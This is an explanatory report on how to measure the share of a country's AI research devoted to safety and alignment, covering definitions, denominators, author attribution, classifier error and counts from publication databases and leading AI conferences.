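# Measuring how much of each country's AI research addresses safety and alignment

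## What is being measured and how a share is built

AI safety research is work on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them from causing harm. Several groups estimate its share of all AI research, usually by dividing the number of safety papers from a place by the number of all AI papers from that place. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a public data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, put the worldwide share at about 2% in its post *Still a drop in the bucket*. Other groups have tried the same calculation with patents, grants and people.

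A science ministry or a foundation will usually want to know how much of its own country's AI research is about making AI safe, and whether that share is rising. No official statistic measures this, mostly because the official categories are too coarse. The National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025), part of the United States' official series on science and engineering, sorts papers into 14 broad fields, in most cases by the journal that published them. An AI paper is usually counted under computer and information sciences, along with the rest of computing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks AI papers separately and sorts them into twenty policy areas, from agriculture to transport. Its methodological note *OpenAlex*, named after the open database of publications it relies on, lists these areas, and AI safety is not among them.

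*Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025), an OECD working paper, reports that countries have no standardised, comparable data on public investment in AI of any kind, so even the total needed to calculate safety's share of funding is missing. In March 2025, the UN Statistical Commission adopted new international rules for national accounts that name AI as an asset for the first time. The first national estimates under those rules should arrive by 2029 or 2030, but they will cover AI as a whole, with no separate category for safety.

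Country assessments of AI safety tend to check whether something exists rather than how much of it there is. For example, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has a criterion that a country meets if its institutions have published AI safety research since 2024, whether they published two papers or two thousand.

So anyone who wants the number has to build it by deciding which research counts as safety research, which counts as AI research, and which country gets the credit. Each decision can change the result considerably.

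### Which research counts as safety

AI safety research has no standard definition. ETO wrote its own with subject experts because it could find no authoritative journal of AI safety and no agreed category in the main paper repositories. ETO counts a paper if its main subject is getting AI systems to do their intended job, with few harmful side effects, under real conditions of use. This includes work on robustness (whether a system still works on unfamiliar or malicious inputs), explainability, unwanted bias, monitoring and control, and alignment with human values. The definition applies to any AI system, including credit-scoring models and self-driving cars. This report calls this the *broad safety definition*.

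*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which classifies papers from leading AI conferences, uses a much narrower definition, the *frontier safety definition*. This definition limits safety research to work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment (the system pursues goals its developers did not intend), misuse and loss of human control. Bias and discrimination go into a separate class called ethics, and the robustness of ordinary systems goes into another called reliability. Silva and Oduro argue that the definition leaves out racial harm, but they adopted it because it governs which risks trigger action inside AI companies.

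Four papers show how far apart the two definitions are.

- Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) examined whether commercial systems that classify faces by gender make more errors for some groups than for others. It is a study of unwanted bias, so the broad definition includes it. The frontier definition sends it to ethics.
- *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, studied a deployed system that helped decide which patients got referred for extra care. The result is the same: broad yes, frontier no.
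- *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), by Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, surveys ways of explaining the outputs of AI models. Explainability is on ETO's list and review papers are eligible. Silva and Oduro cite this very survey when they describe what belongs under reliability.
- *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, goes the other way. Silva and Oduro drew on it for their account of what frontier safety is. ETO's rules ordinarily leave out research agendas, so a document with "AI safety research" in its title would probably not count as AI safety research.

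Because of that last case, the frontier definition isn't quite a subset of the broad one. Most public policy papers also don't easily meet ETO's definition, while the frontier taxonomy includes policy and strategy.

Under the frontier definition, uses of the same technique can also fall into different categories. Attacks that fool large language models count as safety research, while those that fool narrow image classifiers count as reliability research. The broad definition counts both as safety. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, counts as frontier safety even if the model is a toy, provided the insight is general.

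The better definition depends on the reader's concern. An official who oversees hiring software or medical devices needs the broad one, because the frontier definition would leave out most of the relevant work. Someone worried about losing control of very capable systems needs the frontier one, since a broad count could rise for years through bias and explainability papers alone. Comparing a broad figure for one country with a frontier figure for another makes no sense.

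### Which research counts as AI

The denominator, the count of all AI papers, affects the share as much as the numerator does but gets less attention. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its Merged Academic Corpus, a database of over 280 million articles, ETO identifies AI papers using models trained on subject tags from the preprint server arXiv. Any paper that those models label as computer vision, language processing or robotics also counts as AI. The OECD is stricter and counts a vision or language paper only if OpenAlex also classifies it as artificial intelligence or machine learning. *OpenAlex* describes the results as likely to be conservative.

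Suppose a country has 500 safety papers. If a broad definition of AI research covers 25,000 of its papers, the safety share is 2%. If a narrower definition covers 12,500, including all 500 safety papers, the share is 4%, even though the amount of safety research hasn't changed.

Using a different denominator changes what the share measures. Silva and Oduro divide by every paper that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes, which leaves out most of the applied work in hospitals, farms and factories that a worldwide database includes. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares safety papers with research on generative AI only. A high share at the top conferences and a low share in a worldwide database could both be correct for the same year.

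### Which country gets the credit

Nearly everyone assigns a paper to the country where its author's employer is located. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the online tool that presents its counts, gives the example of a professor at the University of Texas who moves to the University of Tokyo. Her earlier papers still count toward the United States and her later ones count toward Japan, regardless of where she was born.

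Assigning a paper to a country is harder when its authors work in different countries. Under *whole counting*, which ETO uses, a paper with two authors in Texas and one in Tokyo counts once for the United States and once for Japan. *Fractional counting* splits a single credit between the countries, so the United States gets two thirds and Japan one third. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) follows a cruder rule that assigns the whole paper to the country of the corresponding author, the one who handles correspondence about it.

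The National Science Board's *Bibliometric Data and Terminology* (2018) distinguishes whole counting, which measures how many papers a country took part in, from fractional counting, which measures how much it contributed. The Board uses fractional counts for national output because whole counts add up to more papers than exist.

Whole and fractional counting give a country about the same safety share only if its safety papers are about as international as its other AI papers. Suppose a country has 300 safety papers among 10,000 AI papers, a share of 3% under whole counting. Half of the safety papers and a fifth of all the AI papers have foreign co-authors, and half of the authors on each joint paper are abroad. Fractional counting then gives the country 225 safety papers and 9,000 AI papers, and its share drops to 2.5%.

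Some papers can't be assigned to a country, because the OECD has information on authors' institutions for only about 51% of the AI publications in OpenAlex. This badly distorts a count of a country's safety papers. It distorts the safety share of its AI papers less, as long as safety papers and other papers are equally likely to lack the information, which somebody would have to check.

### Safety share, world share and specialisation

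Even after these decisions, people use a country's "share" of safety research to mean two different percentages. The *safety share* is a country's safety papers divided by all of its own AI papers. The *world share* is its safety papers divided by the world's safety papers. The example below uses two invented countries in an invented world.

| | Safety papers | AI papers | Safety share | World share | Specialisation index |
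|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 300 | 10,000 | 3% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Country B | 400 | 40,000 | 1% | 20% | 0.5 |
| World | 2,000 | 100,000 | 2% | 100% | 1 |

B publishes more safety research than A and has the larger world share, but A devotes three times as much of its AI research to safety. A newspaper could use the same table to report either that B leads A in AI safety or that B neglects it compared with A. World share mostly reflects the size of a country's research system. The ministry wants to know how much of the country's own effort goes to safety, so the safety share is the relevant measure.

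The last column compares each country with the world average. NCSES's *Publications Output*, from the US federal agency for science statistics, uses this *specialisation index* to compare countries across scientific fields. Applied to safety, it is:

**specialisation index = (country's safety papers ÷ country's AI papers) ÷ (world's safety papers ÷ world's AI papers)**

For A, that is 3% divided by 2%, or 1.5, so A is 50% more focused on safety than the world as a whole. For B, it is 1% divided by 2%, or 0.5. Dividing a country's share of the world's safety papers by its share of the world's AI papers gives the same number. For B, that is 20% divided by 40%, or 0.5.

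The rearranged version shows that a country's share of AI papers limits its score. No country can write more than all of the world's safety papers, so B, with 40% of the AI papers, can never score above 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, while A could in principle reach 10. Small countries can therefore reach higher scores than large ones can. The index is also relative, so if every country doubled its safety share, no country's index would change.

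The safety share can fall even when safety research has not shrunk. If country A keeps publishing 300 safety papers a year while its total AI output grows from 10,000 to 15,000 papers, its share falls from 3% to 2%. Whether this is bad depends on what the extra 5,000 papers are about. Safety research may well be falling behind if they are about making AI systems more powerful, but if they are about using existing AI to read X-rays, it is less obvious that anything has got worse. Readers need both raw counts to interpret a trend in the share.

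### Errors in the labels

No one can read hundreds of thousands of papers, so a *classifier* usually labels them. This is a model that marks each paper as safety research or not, typically from the title and abstract. Suppose a collection contains 140 safety papers, and the classifier labels 100 papers as safety, 70 of them correctly. Its *precision*, the fraction of papers labelled as safety that are safety papers, is 70%. Its *recall*, the fraction of all safety papers that it found, is 70 out of 140, or 50%.

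Raising recall usually lowers precision, and vice versa. Silva and Oduro favoured recall in their first round of screening, reasoning that a second round could remove papers wrongly kept but could not recover those wrongly dropped. In a total, the two kinds of error partly cancel. The true number equals the labelled number times precision divided by recall, so 100 labelled papers with a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 0.5 imply a true total of 100 × 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 140. If precision and recall were equal, the total would be exactly right even if the classifier mislabelled many individual papers. Comparing countries by these totals is riskier, because the classifier may do better on one country's papers than on another's.

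Someone also has to decide which papers count as safety research, and people differ. *Intercoder agreement* is how often two people, or two models, give the same paper the same label. It can be misleadingly high when safety papers are rare. Suppose two readers label the same 100 papers and each marks two as safety research, but only one paper is on both lists. They agree on 98 of the 100 papers, but on only one of the three that either reader marked as safety research. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa as well, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance; 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In this example, chance alone would produce about 96% agreement, and kappa is about 0.49.

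### What papers, patents, money and people stand in for

Nobody can observe "effort on safety" directly, so papers and patents serve as proxies. Papers cover only the research that people chose to make public, not what companies or armies keep to themselves. Patents cover inventions that someone hopes to protect and perhaps sell. They are also assigned to countries differently from papers. ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics* credits a patent to the place where the inventor first filed for it, and about half of the applications filed in the United States come from overseas, so a patent credited to the United States may not be for an American invention.

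Funding is an input used as a proxy for the priority funders give a subject, but the same amount of money pays for more researchers in some countries than in others. Announced sums are especially hard to interpret because, as Fonteneau and colleagues point out, some are actual spending while others are soft commitments or plans spread over several years. Headcounts are a proxy for how many people are available to do the work. They depend on whether a professor who spends one day a week on safety counts as one researcher, a fifth of one, or none.

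Most people who do this counting are interested in *neglectedness*, which is how little effort a problem receives relative to its importance. They take it as a sign of how much additional effort would achieve, since the first few researchers on a problem are usually thought to pick up the easiest gains. A safety share is relevant to neglectedness but isn't enough to determine it, because the calculation doesn't include importance. If 2% of 100,000 papers are about safety, those 2,000 papers might be plenty for a minor problem but far too few for a grave one.

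## Counts from worldwide publication databases

ETO's figure of about 2% comes from a trained classifier. Researchers had earlier looked for safety papers by searching for keywords, and then by finding groups of papers that cite one another.

### Keywords and citation clusters

*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) is an early count based on searches of three large indexes of academic work, Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. Their 13 queries covered topics from explainability to reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in its goal. They adjusted the queries on Scopus until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, but this did not check how many relevant papers the queries missed. They found strong growth after 2015, most of it in interpretability. They did not count AI papers as a whole, so their results do not show what share of AI research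 addresses safety.

Keyword lists also go out of date. *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2020) measured this for AI research in general. Its list of 100 terms, written in early 2019, found 43% of the AI papers on arXiv. The list worked best on papers from 2019 and steadily worse on earlier ones. Such a list can exaggerate growth because it misses a larger share of old papers than of new ones.

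Grouping papers by citation avoids some of the vocabulary problem, since a paper with unusual wording still cites the same work as similar papers. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map of science from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that groups papers into clusters by their citations. They looked for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns its goal from people instead of receiving a fixed one. They used keywords to find 42 candidate clusters, then read titles and sampled abstracts to narrow these to eight in which at least 40% of the papers seemed relevant. Those eight contained 15,197 papers, compared with over 1.9 million in all the clusters made up mostly of AI papers. They concluded that safety may be less than 1% of AI research.

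Their total includes some irrelevant papers, and weighting each cluster by the proportion of relevant papers in its sample reduces it to roughly 12,500. The total also misses every safety paper in the other clusters. They left out the cluster containing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, because most of that cluster is not technical research on a particular safety problem. The method is also hard to repeat, because CSET redrew the map before the study came out and the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form.

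### Building the set of AI papers

ETO first combines records from OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, The Lens, arXiv and Papers with Code. The same paper often appears in several of these sources, perhaps as a preprint and later as a conference paper, and would otherwise be counted more than once. To find duplicates, ETO's software strips accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from titles and abstracts and then compares the records. Two records count as one article if they match on two of four items: title, abstract, reference list and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). One match is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also match. Records from the same year with nearly identical text also count as one article. If the merged records have different years, ETO uses the earliest, so a preprint from December 2022 that a journal printed in 2024 is counted in 2022.

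Next, a model classifies articles as AI or not. Training it takes thousands of reliably labeled examples, which arXiv can supply because authors tag their papers by subject and editors review the tags. Dunham and colleagues counted a paper as AI if it had any of six tags: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, language, robotics or multiagent systems. On arXiv papers held out of training, their model had 83% precision and 85% recall, about twice the recall of their keyword list. Because authors keep tagging new papers, ETO can keep the definition current by retraining the model.

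ETO has since moved to SPECTER, a newer language model trained on scientific papers and the citations between them. *AI on AI* (Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham, 2024) reports that this version was 96% accurate on arXiv papers. On papers from 13 leading AI conferences, its accuracy was only 73%, nine points below that of a version trained on labels from OpenAI's GPT models.

Mistakes at this stage affect the counts of both safety articles and all AI articles, because an article can count as safety research only if the AI model has already classified it as AI research. For example, a study of whether doctors trust a diagnostic system's explanations would be missing from both counts if the model classified it as medicine and not AI.

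### Writing the definition and labelling by hand

To meet the broad safety definition, research must bear directly on how a deployed system behaves. A short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated paper doesn't qualify. The table lists topics ETO ordinarily includes beside similar ones it ordinarily excludes. The crime example in the left-hand column is invented to show how ETO's rule on bias applies.

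| Counts as safety research | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Getting an AI system to follow utilitarian values | Arguing that developers should prefer utilitarian values |
| Making a system work on unfamiliar or corrupted data | Making AI systems more accurate or efficient in general |
| Finding unwanted bias in a system that predicts crime | Using AI to prevent crime |
| Training people to use an AI system properly | Studying how widespread AI might destabilise governments |
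| Testing and verifying a system in its real setting | Most work on machine learning that preserves privacy |

Some of ETO's inclusion criteria are broad. For example, it counts research on AI systems that coordinate with people or other machines, although much of that work has little to do with preventing harm. It excludes studies of AI safety research, and its annotators leave out papers whose subject is unclear. Juric and colleagues also searched for privacy and policy papers, so their definition of "AI safety" overlaps only partly with ETO's.

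Once the definition was written, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as safety research or not. Some articles came from AI research in general and others from conferences, workshops and repositories relevant to safety, presumably because a random sample of AI papers would have contained very few safety papers. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles using the same definition, and their labels matched the originals for 75% of them. A model trained on these labels can't distinguish safety research from other research much more clearly than the annotators did.

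### Training the classifier with weak supervision

A few thousand examples is not many for a subject this varied. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) describes labelling training data as one of the major roadblocks to using machine learning. Programmatic weak supervision addresses this by having people write rules that label articles automatically, accepting that some labels will be wrong. ETO used a commercial platform built on this approach. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) introduced an earlier system of the same kind and tested it with subject experts. The experts built models 2.8 times as fast with it, and the models performed 45.5% better on average than ones that relied on seven hours of hand labelling.

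A hypothetical rule of the kind ETO wrote would label an article as safety research if its abstract contains "adversarial example", and otherwise give it no label. This rule would correctly label a paper on defending image classifiers against doctored pictures, but would mislabel one that uses adversarial examples only to raise a model's benchmark score. A second rule might catch that paper by labelling an article as *not* safety research if its abstract contains "outperforms the state of the art".

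When two rules give the same paper different labels, the software has to choose between them without a correct answer to check against. Roughly, it estimates how reliable each rule is from how often the rules agree with one another across thousands of articles, then gives the reliable ones more weight. The result is a "weak" label, which is often right even though nobody has read the article.

*Language Models in the Loop* (2022) calls this step the method's key technical challenge and warns that rules can have more systematic biases and correlations than human annotators do. If ten rules all depend on the same fashionable vocabulary, they will agree because they share that vocabulary, whether or not they are right, and the software may trust them too much.

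ETO used 83 rules, of which 69 matched words, text patterns or dates and 14 relied on groups of articles with similar wording. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on the articles it used for development. Of those articles, 99% matched at least one rule, the average article matched about five, and the rules conflicted on 10.5%.

ETO then ran the rules over the hand-labelled articles and 15,000 other AI articles, and trained a logistic regression on the resulting weak labels. This model gives each feature of an article a positive or negative weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability that the article is safety research. It is more useful than the rules alone because it can learn from words that often appear in safety papers but aren't in any rule.

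On hand-labelled articles set aside for validation, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. ETO gives its F1 score, a kind of average of the two, as 76.3%. The documentation also gives an F1 of 82.5%, but that figure is an average that includes the classifier's performance on articles that aren't about safety.

The classifier dates from 2023, and ETO's change log records no retraining since. Safety research has adopted much new vocabulary from work on language models in that time. A trained regression should lose less accuracy over time than a bare keyword list, but most of the rules behind it match text, so it may well miss more safety papers from 2024 than from 2021.

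ETO has a newer method for some other subjects but still uses the 2023 classifier for safety. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) describes the newer method, in which a language model summarises each paper in one sentence and then classifies the summary. On a test sample, it identified research on developing large language models with 88% precision and 100% recall, though that subject may be easier to recognise than safety.

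### The first two releases

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, from 2024, reported about 30,000 safety articles worldwide for 2017–2022. The annual number grew 315% over the period, and safety made up 2% of AI research. A year later, ETO counted about 45,000 articles for 2018–2023. The annual number grew 312% over that period, and safety's share was again about 2%.

Prominent clusters of safety research in the first release covered data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and detecting unfamiliar inputs. Most of that work would not meet the frontier safety definition, so a frontier count from the same database would be well below 2%.

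In the first release, safety articles averaged 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. Multiplying these averages by the number of articles suggests that safety received about 5% of all citations to AI research, twice its share of the papers. In the second release, the safety average fell to 28, while the AI average stayed at 16. The drop may be because safety research has grown faster, so more of its papers are recent and have had less time to collect citations. A few highly cited papers can also raise an average substantially, so these figures don't show that a typical safety paper gets more attention.

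### Why fast growth barely moves the share

AI safety research quadrupled but still accounts for 2% of AI research. ETO explains that AI research as a whole is growing too, which is true but only part of the answer. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI research grew 121% between 2017 and 2022, which means that the number of AI papers multiplied by 2.21. Safety papers grew 315%, or multiplied by 4.15. The safety share of a single year's papers must therefore have nearly doubled, rising by a factor of 4.15 ÷ 2.21, or 1.88.

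The 2% figure doesn't show this because it pools six years of papers. ETO counted about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017–2022, so 30,000 safety articles are roughly 2.5% of the total, which ETO reports as 2%. If both fields grew at steady rates, the share would have been about 1.7% in 2017 and 3.2% in 2022. Consecutive releases also share five of their six years, so even a large change in the newest year changes the pooled figure only slightly.

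The share stays small in any case because safety research started from a low base. Again assuming steady growth, researchers worldwide published about 6,900 more safety papers in 2022 than in 2017. They also published about 150,000 more AI papers on other subjects, or about 22 for each additional safety paper.

Rounding probably hides some of the rise as well. If 45,000 articles were 2% of AI research, there would be 2.25 million AI articles, nearly twice as many as ETO had counted for a period that began and ended one year earlier. So the share in the second release was probably closer to 3% than to 2%.

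### The latest figures

ETO has since updated its figures to cover 2019–2024. The safety page of its Research Almanac lists articles by country but gives no world total, which can be estimated from one country's count and share. The United States has 11,829 safety articles, which ETO gives as 21% of the world's, implying a total of about 56,000. ETO's page for AI research gives China's 459,932 articles as 25% of the world's, implying about 1.8 million AI articles. Safety's share of AI articles is therefore about 3%, or between 2.9% and 3.2% allowing for rounding in the percentages.

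For comparison, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine for the same years, more than three times the number on safety. It also reports more than 130,000 articles on large language models.

The 3% isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 2% because the underlying database has changed. Toner and Acharya used a version that included China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large collection of Chinese journals. ETO has lost access to many China-based journals, and it updated its sources again in August 2025. These changes may account for part of the apparent rise. The growth rates from the first release are better evidence that the share has risen, because they compare years within a single version of the database.

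ETO also warns that the newest two years of its data may be materially incomplete, since its sources take time to add publications. ETO's *Research Almanac*, last updated on August 11, 2026, stops at 2024, but the counts for its final years could still rise. Because the missing papers are mostly from the end of the period, they make growth look slower. They distort safety's share of AI research only if safety papers reach the database faster or more slowly than other AI papers. If safety researchers post preprints more often than people who apply AI in hospitals or factories, the latest share is slightly too high.

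The classifier covers only articles with an English title or abstract, so both the AI total and the safety total omit work published only in Chinese, Japanese or any other language. Toner and Acharya searched their map with Chinese translations of their keywords and found no additional clusters. They took this to suggest that Chinese safety researchers either published in English or cited enough English-language work to appear in the clusters already found. The check was informal, is several years old, and covered only three technical areas.

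Readers can calculate a separate safety share for each year, which is a better figure than the pooled share, using the labels ETO publishes for individual articles in OpenAlex. The labels include whether each AI article is about safety, and ETO updates them monthly. CSET (2026) posted a file of these labels in May. They cover only articles in OpenAlex, so the totals won't exactly match the Almanac's.

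## Counts from the proceedings of leading AI conferences

AI researchers publish much of their best-known work at a few annual conferences instead of in journals. Three of the most prominent are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). They accept 20% to 30% of submissions and post the title and abstract of every accepted paper. The resulting list is complete and short enough for a language model to read in full, but it is a much narrower sample of AI research than ETO's database.

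### Every paper at three conferences

One public dataset covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, assigned each paper to one of four classes based on its title and abstract: frontier safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as frontier safety.

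| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The safety share grew about 25-fold, but from a base of only nine papers in 2019. If the model missed another nine that year, the true growth would be half as large. The recent figures are more reliable because they are based on more papers. The share doubled between 2024 and 2026, as the number of safety papers rose from 370 to 999.

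The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place when the dataset appeared. The three conferences have similar safety shares, so this probably matters little. If NeurIPS accepts about 5,300 papers in 2026, as it did in 2025, and only 6.1% of them are about safety, the 2026 share would be about 7.7%, still well above the year before.

### A permissive screen and a stricter second reading

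Silva and Oduro covered more conferences over a slightly shorter period, 2020 to 2025. They included the same three conferences and added AAAI (a general AI conference), three conferences on language processing, and three on the ethics and social effects of AI. They dropped 54 papers without usable abstracts, which left 69,290. Machine learning and general AI conferences supplied 76.5% of these, and the ethics conferences 2.5%.

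Silva and Oduro classified the papers in two stages, because a classifier that reads each paper only once has to settle doubtful cases immediately. In the first stage, a cheap language model read every title and abstract and sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, with instructions to choose safety or ethics whenever it was unsure. This screen kept 3,172 papers, or 4.6% of the total, as possible safety research.

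A variant of the same model then reread those candidates, using instructions of about 4,100 words that included worked examples of borderline cases. It scored how central safety was to each paper: 1 for a side note, 2 for one of several equal goals and 3 for the main goal. Silva and Oduro discarded every paper that scored 1, which left 2,182 confirmed safety papers, or 3.1% of the total.

For example, the abstract of a paper on compressing language models might end by remarking that smaller models are easier to check for hidden goals. The screen might well keep the paper, because the abstract mentions a safety concern and the screening model is instructed to keep doubtful cases. On the second reading, the paper would score 1 and be excluded.

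The screened count is an upper bound because the screen should let in many papers that don't belong and lose few that do. The bound isn't strict, since a safety paper that the screen drops never gets a second reading. The second reading also can't move a paper from one class to another. If the model classifies an ethics paper as safety on the second reading, it records the disagreement, but the paper stays in ethics. The main advantage of this design is that using the long instructions only for the candidates cost about 81% less than using them for every paper.

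Confirmed safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of accepted papers) in 2020 to 160 (1.5%) in 2023, 580 (4.0%) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Safety overtook ethics in 2025, when there were 1,213 ethics papers. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout the period.

Silva and Oduro describe the rise in the confirmed share, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, as roughly a 13-fold increase. They checked whether their permissive screen could have produced the growth and found that the confirmed share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the screened share every year. That gap implies a screened share of 2% or slightly more in 2020 and about 8% in 2025. Both shares therefore grew by about six percentage points, but the screened share grew only about fourfold, which makes the multiple much less reliable than the percentage-point increase.

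Both counts give 1.5% for 2023, and they differ by 0.2 percentage points for 2024 and 0.3 for 2025. This close agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if the counts were independent. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supply 59% of Silva and Oduro's papers, and both counts rely on DeepSeek models and use nearly the same four classes. If DeepSeek's models misclassify some kind of paper, both counts probably contain the same error.

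### Keywords before the model

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines how often safety researchers and ethics researchers write papers together. It found that over 80% of collaborations are within one of the two groups. For this analysis, Roytburg and Miller identified safety and ethics papers among 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Unlike Silva and Oduro's collection, theirs includes published workshop papers and demonstrations. About half of the papers come from language-processing conferences, and the collection lacks the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML.

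A search for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords first cut the collection to 11,831 papers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then screened their titles and abstracts and kept the 6,442 whose main contribution was to safety or ethics.

The 6,442 papers are 6.3% of the collection. This share covers safety and ethics together over six years, so it isn't directly comparable with Silva and Oduro's 6.4% for 2025. Of these papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. The safety share is therefore 2.8%, or 3.4% including the papers that matched both. Silva and Oduro's confirmed share for all six years, 3.1%, falls between the two, though largely by coincidence. Roytburg and Miller count work on the robustness of AI systems generally, and when Silva and Oduro looked up Roytburg and Miller's safety papers, they found only about a quarter in their own safety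 class.

A keyword stage also removes papers without any of the listed terms before the model reads them. Having the model read every paper avoids this problem. The keywords passed 12.8% of NeurIPS papers but only 5.8% of ICLR papers. Gemini then rejected almost half of the NeurIPS candidates and just 11 of the 613 from ICLR. Researchers submit similar work to both conferences, so the gap more likely comes from the keyword matching or the underlying records than from what people study.

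### What the safety papers are about

The three-conference dataset and Silva and Oduro's dataset both assign each safety paper one main topic. The table shows the six largest topics and four small ones that come up often in public warnings about AI.

| Topic | What it involves | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 | Three conferences, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 761 | 657 |
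| Red-teaming | Attacking a model on purpose to find its failures | 422 | 286 |
| Alignment training | Training a model to act as people intend | 398 | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Making models withstand attacks | 127 | 298 |
| Safeguards | Filters and other protections around a model | 124 | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that people can't easily check | 113 | 164 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that hide their goals or mislead people | 14 | 34 |
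| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing whether a model could do serious harm | 11 | 55 |
| Control | Containing a model even if it tries to cause harm | 2 | 9 |
| Biorisk | Misuse of AI to create biological threats | 1 | 3 |
| All safety papers | | 2,182 | 2,328 |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted, and the four small topics make up 1.3% (28 papers). In the three-conference dataset, the same four topics make up 4.3% (101 papers), perhaps because several of them are new and 43% of that dataset's safety papers date from 2026.

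Papers on deceptive models are probably less rare than the table suggests. Each paper gets only one main topic, so one that uses interpretability to catch a deceptive model may well count under interpretability. The boundaries between topics also differ between datasets. Silva and Oduro's dataset has more than three times as many papers on red-teaming as on adversarial robustness, while the other has slightly more on robustness. Together, the two topics make up 25% of the safety papers in both datasets.

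In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability and closely related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to about a third in 2025, while work on attacking, constraining and testing models rose from 18% to 60%. There were only 34 safety papers in 2020, and the percentages work out to about 19 on interpretability that year and more than 400 in 2025. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act, held steady at about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025. Its share fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because other areas grew, though Silva and Oduro write that it almost disappeared.

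Percentages from the early years generally deserve little weight. In the three-conference dataset, the largest topic from 2020 to 2022 is adversarial robustness rather than interpretability. With 26 to 48 safety papers a year, labeling a few papers differently is enough to change the order of topics.

Silva and Oduro also recorded what kind of evidence each paper relies on. Of the safety papers, 94% use automated metrics, 38% analyse a model's internals, 21% design attacks, about 1% study people and 0.8% draw on systems already in use. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight safety papers mention race and none names Black communities, which is central to Silva and Oduro's case that the field's definition of safety leaves out racial harm. They acknowledge that some of this absence follows from their own rules, which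 classify most work on social bias as ethics. The rules don't explain all of it, because safety includes a topic called harm and trustworthiness evaluations, which explicitly covers biased outputs, and none of the 91 papers in that topic gives race a substantial role.

### How much of the growth comes from the definition

The frontier definition counts attacks on large language models but not attacks on narrow image classifiers, so a team that spent 2020 fooling image classifiers and 2025 fooling chatbots would be counted as having moved into safety, though its work had changed little. Many researchers have made that kind of move. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on overlooked AI risks, reports that papers related to generative AI rose from about 15% of all papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language-processing conferences in 2022 to about 50% in 2025.

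Safety's share of papers grows much more slowly under broader definitions. *Brainrot* uses a looser category of AI safety, which grew from about 600 papers in 2022 to over 2,000 in 2025, while its share rose from about 9% to about 12%. In Silva and Oduro's data, the combined share of safety and ethics papers rose about 2.4-fold, from 5.1% in 2020 to 12.4% in 2025, while the share for safety alone rose 13-fold.

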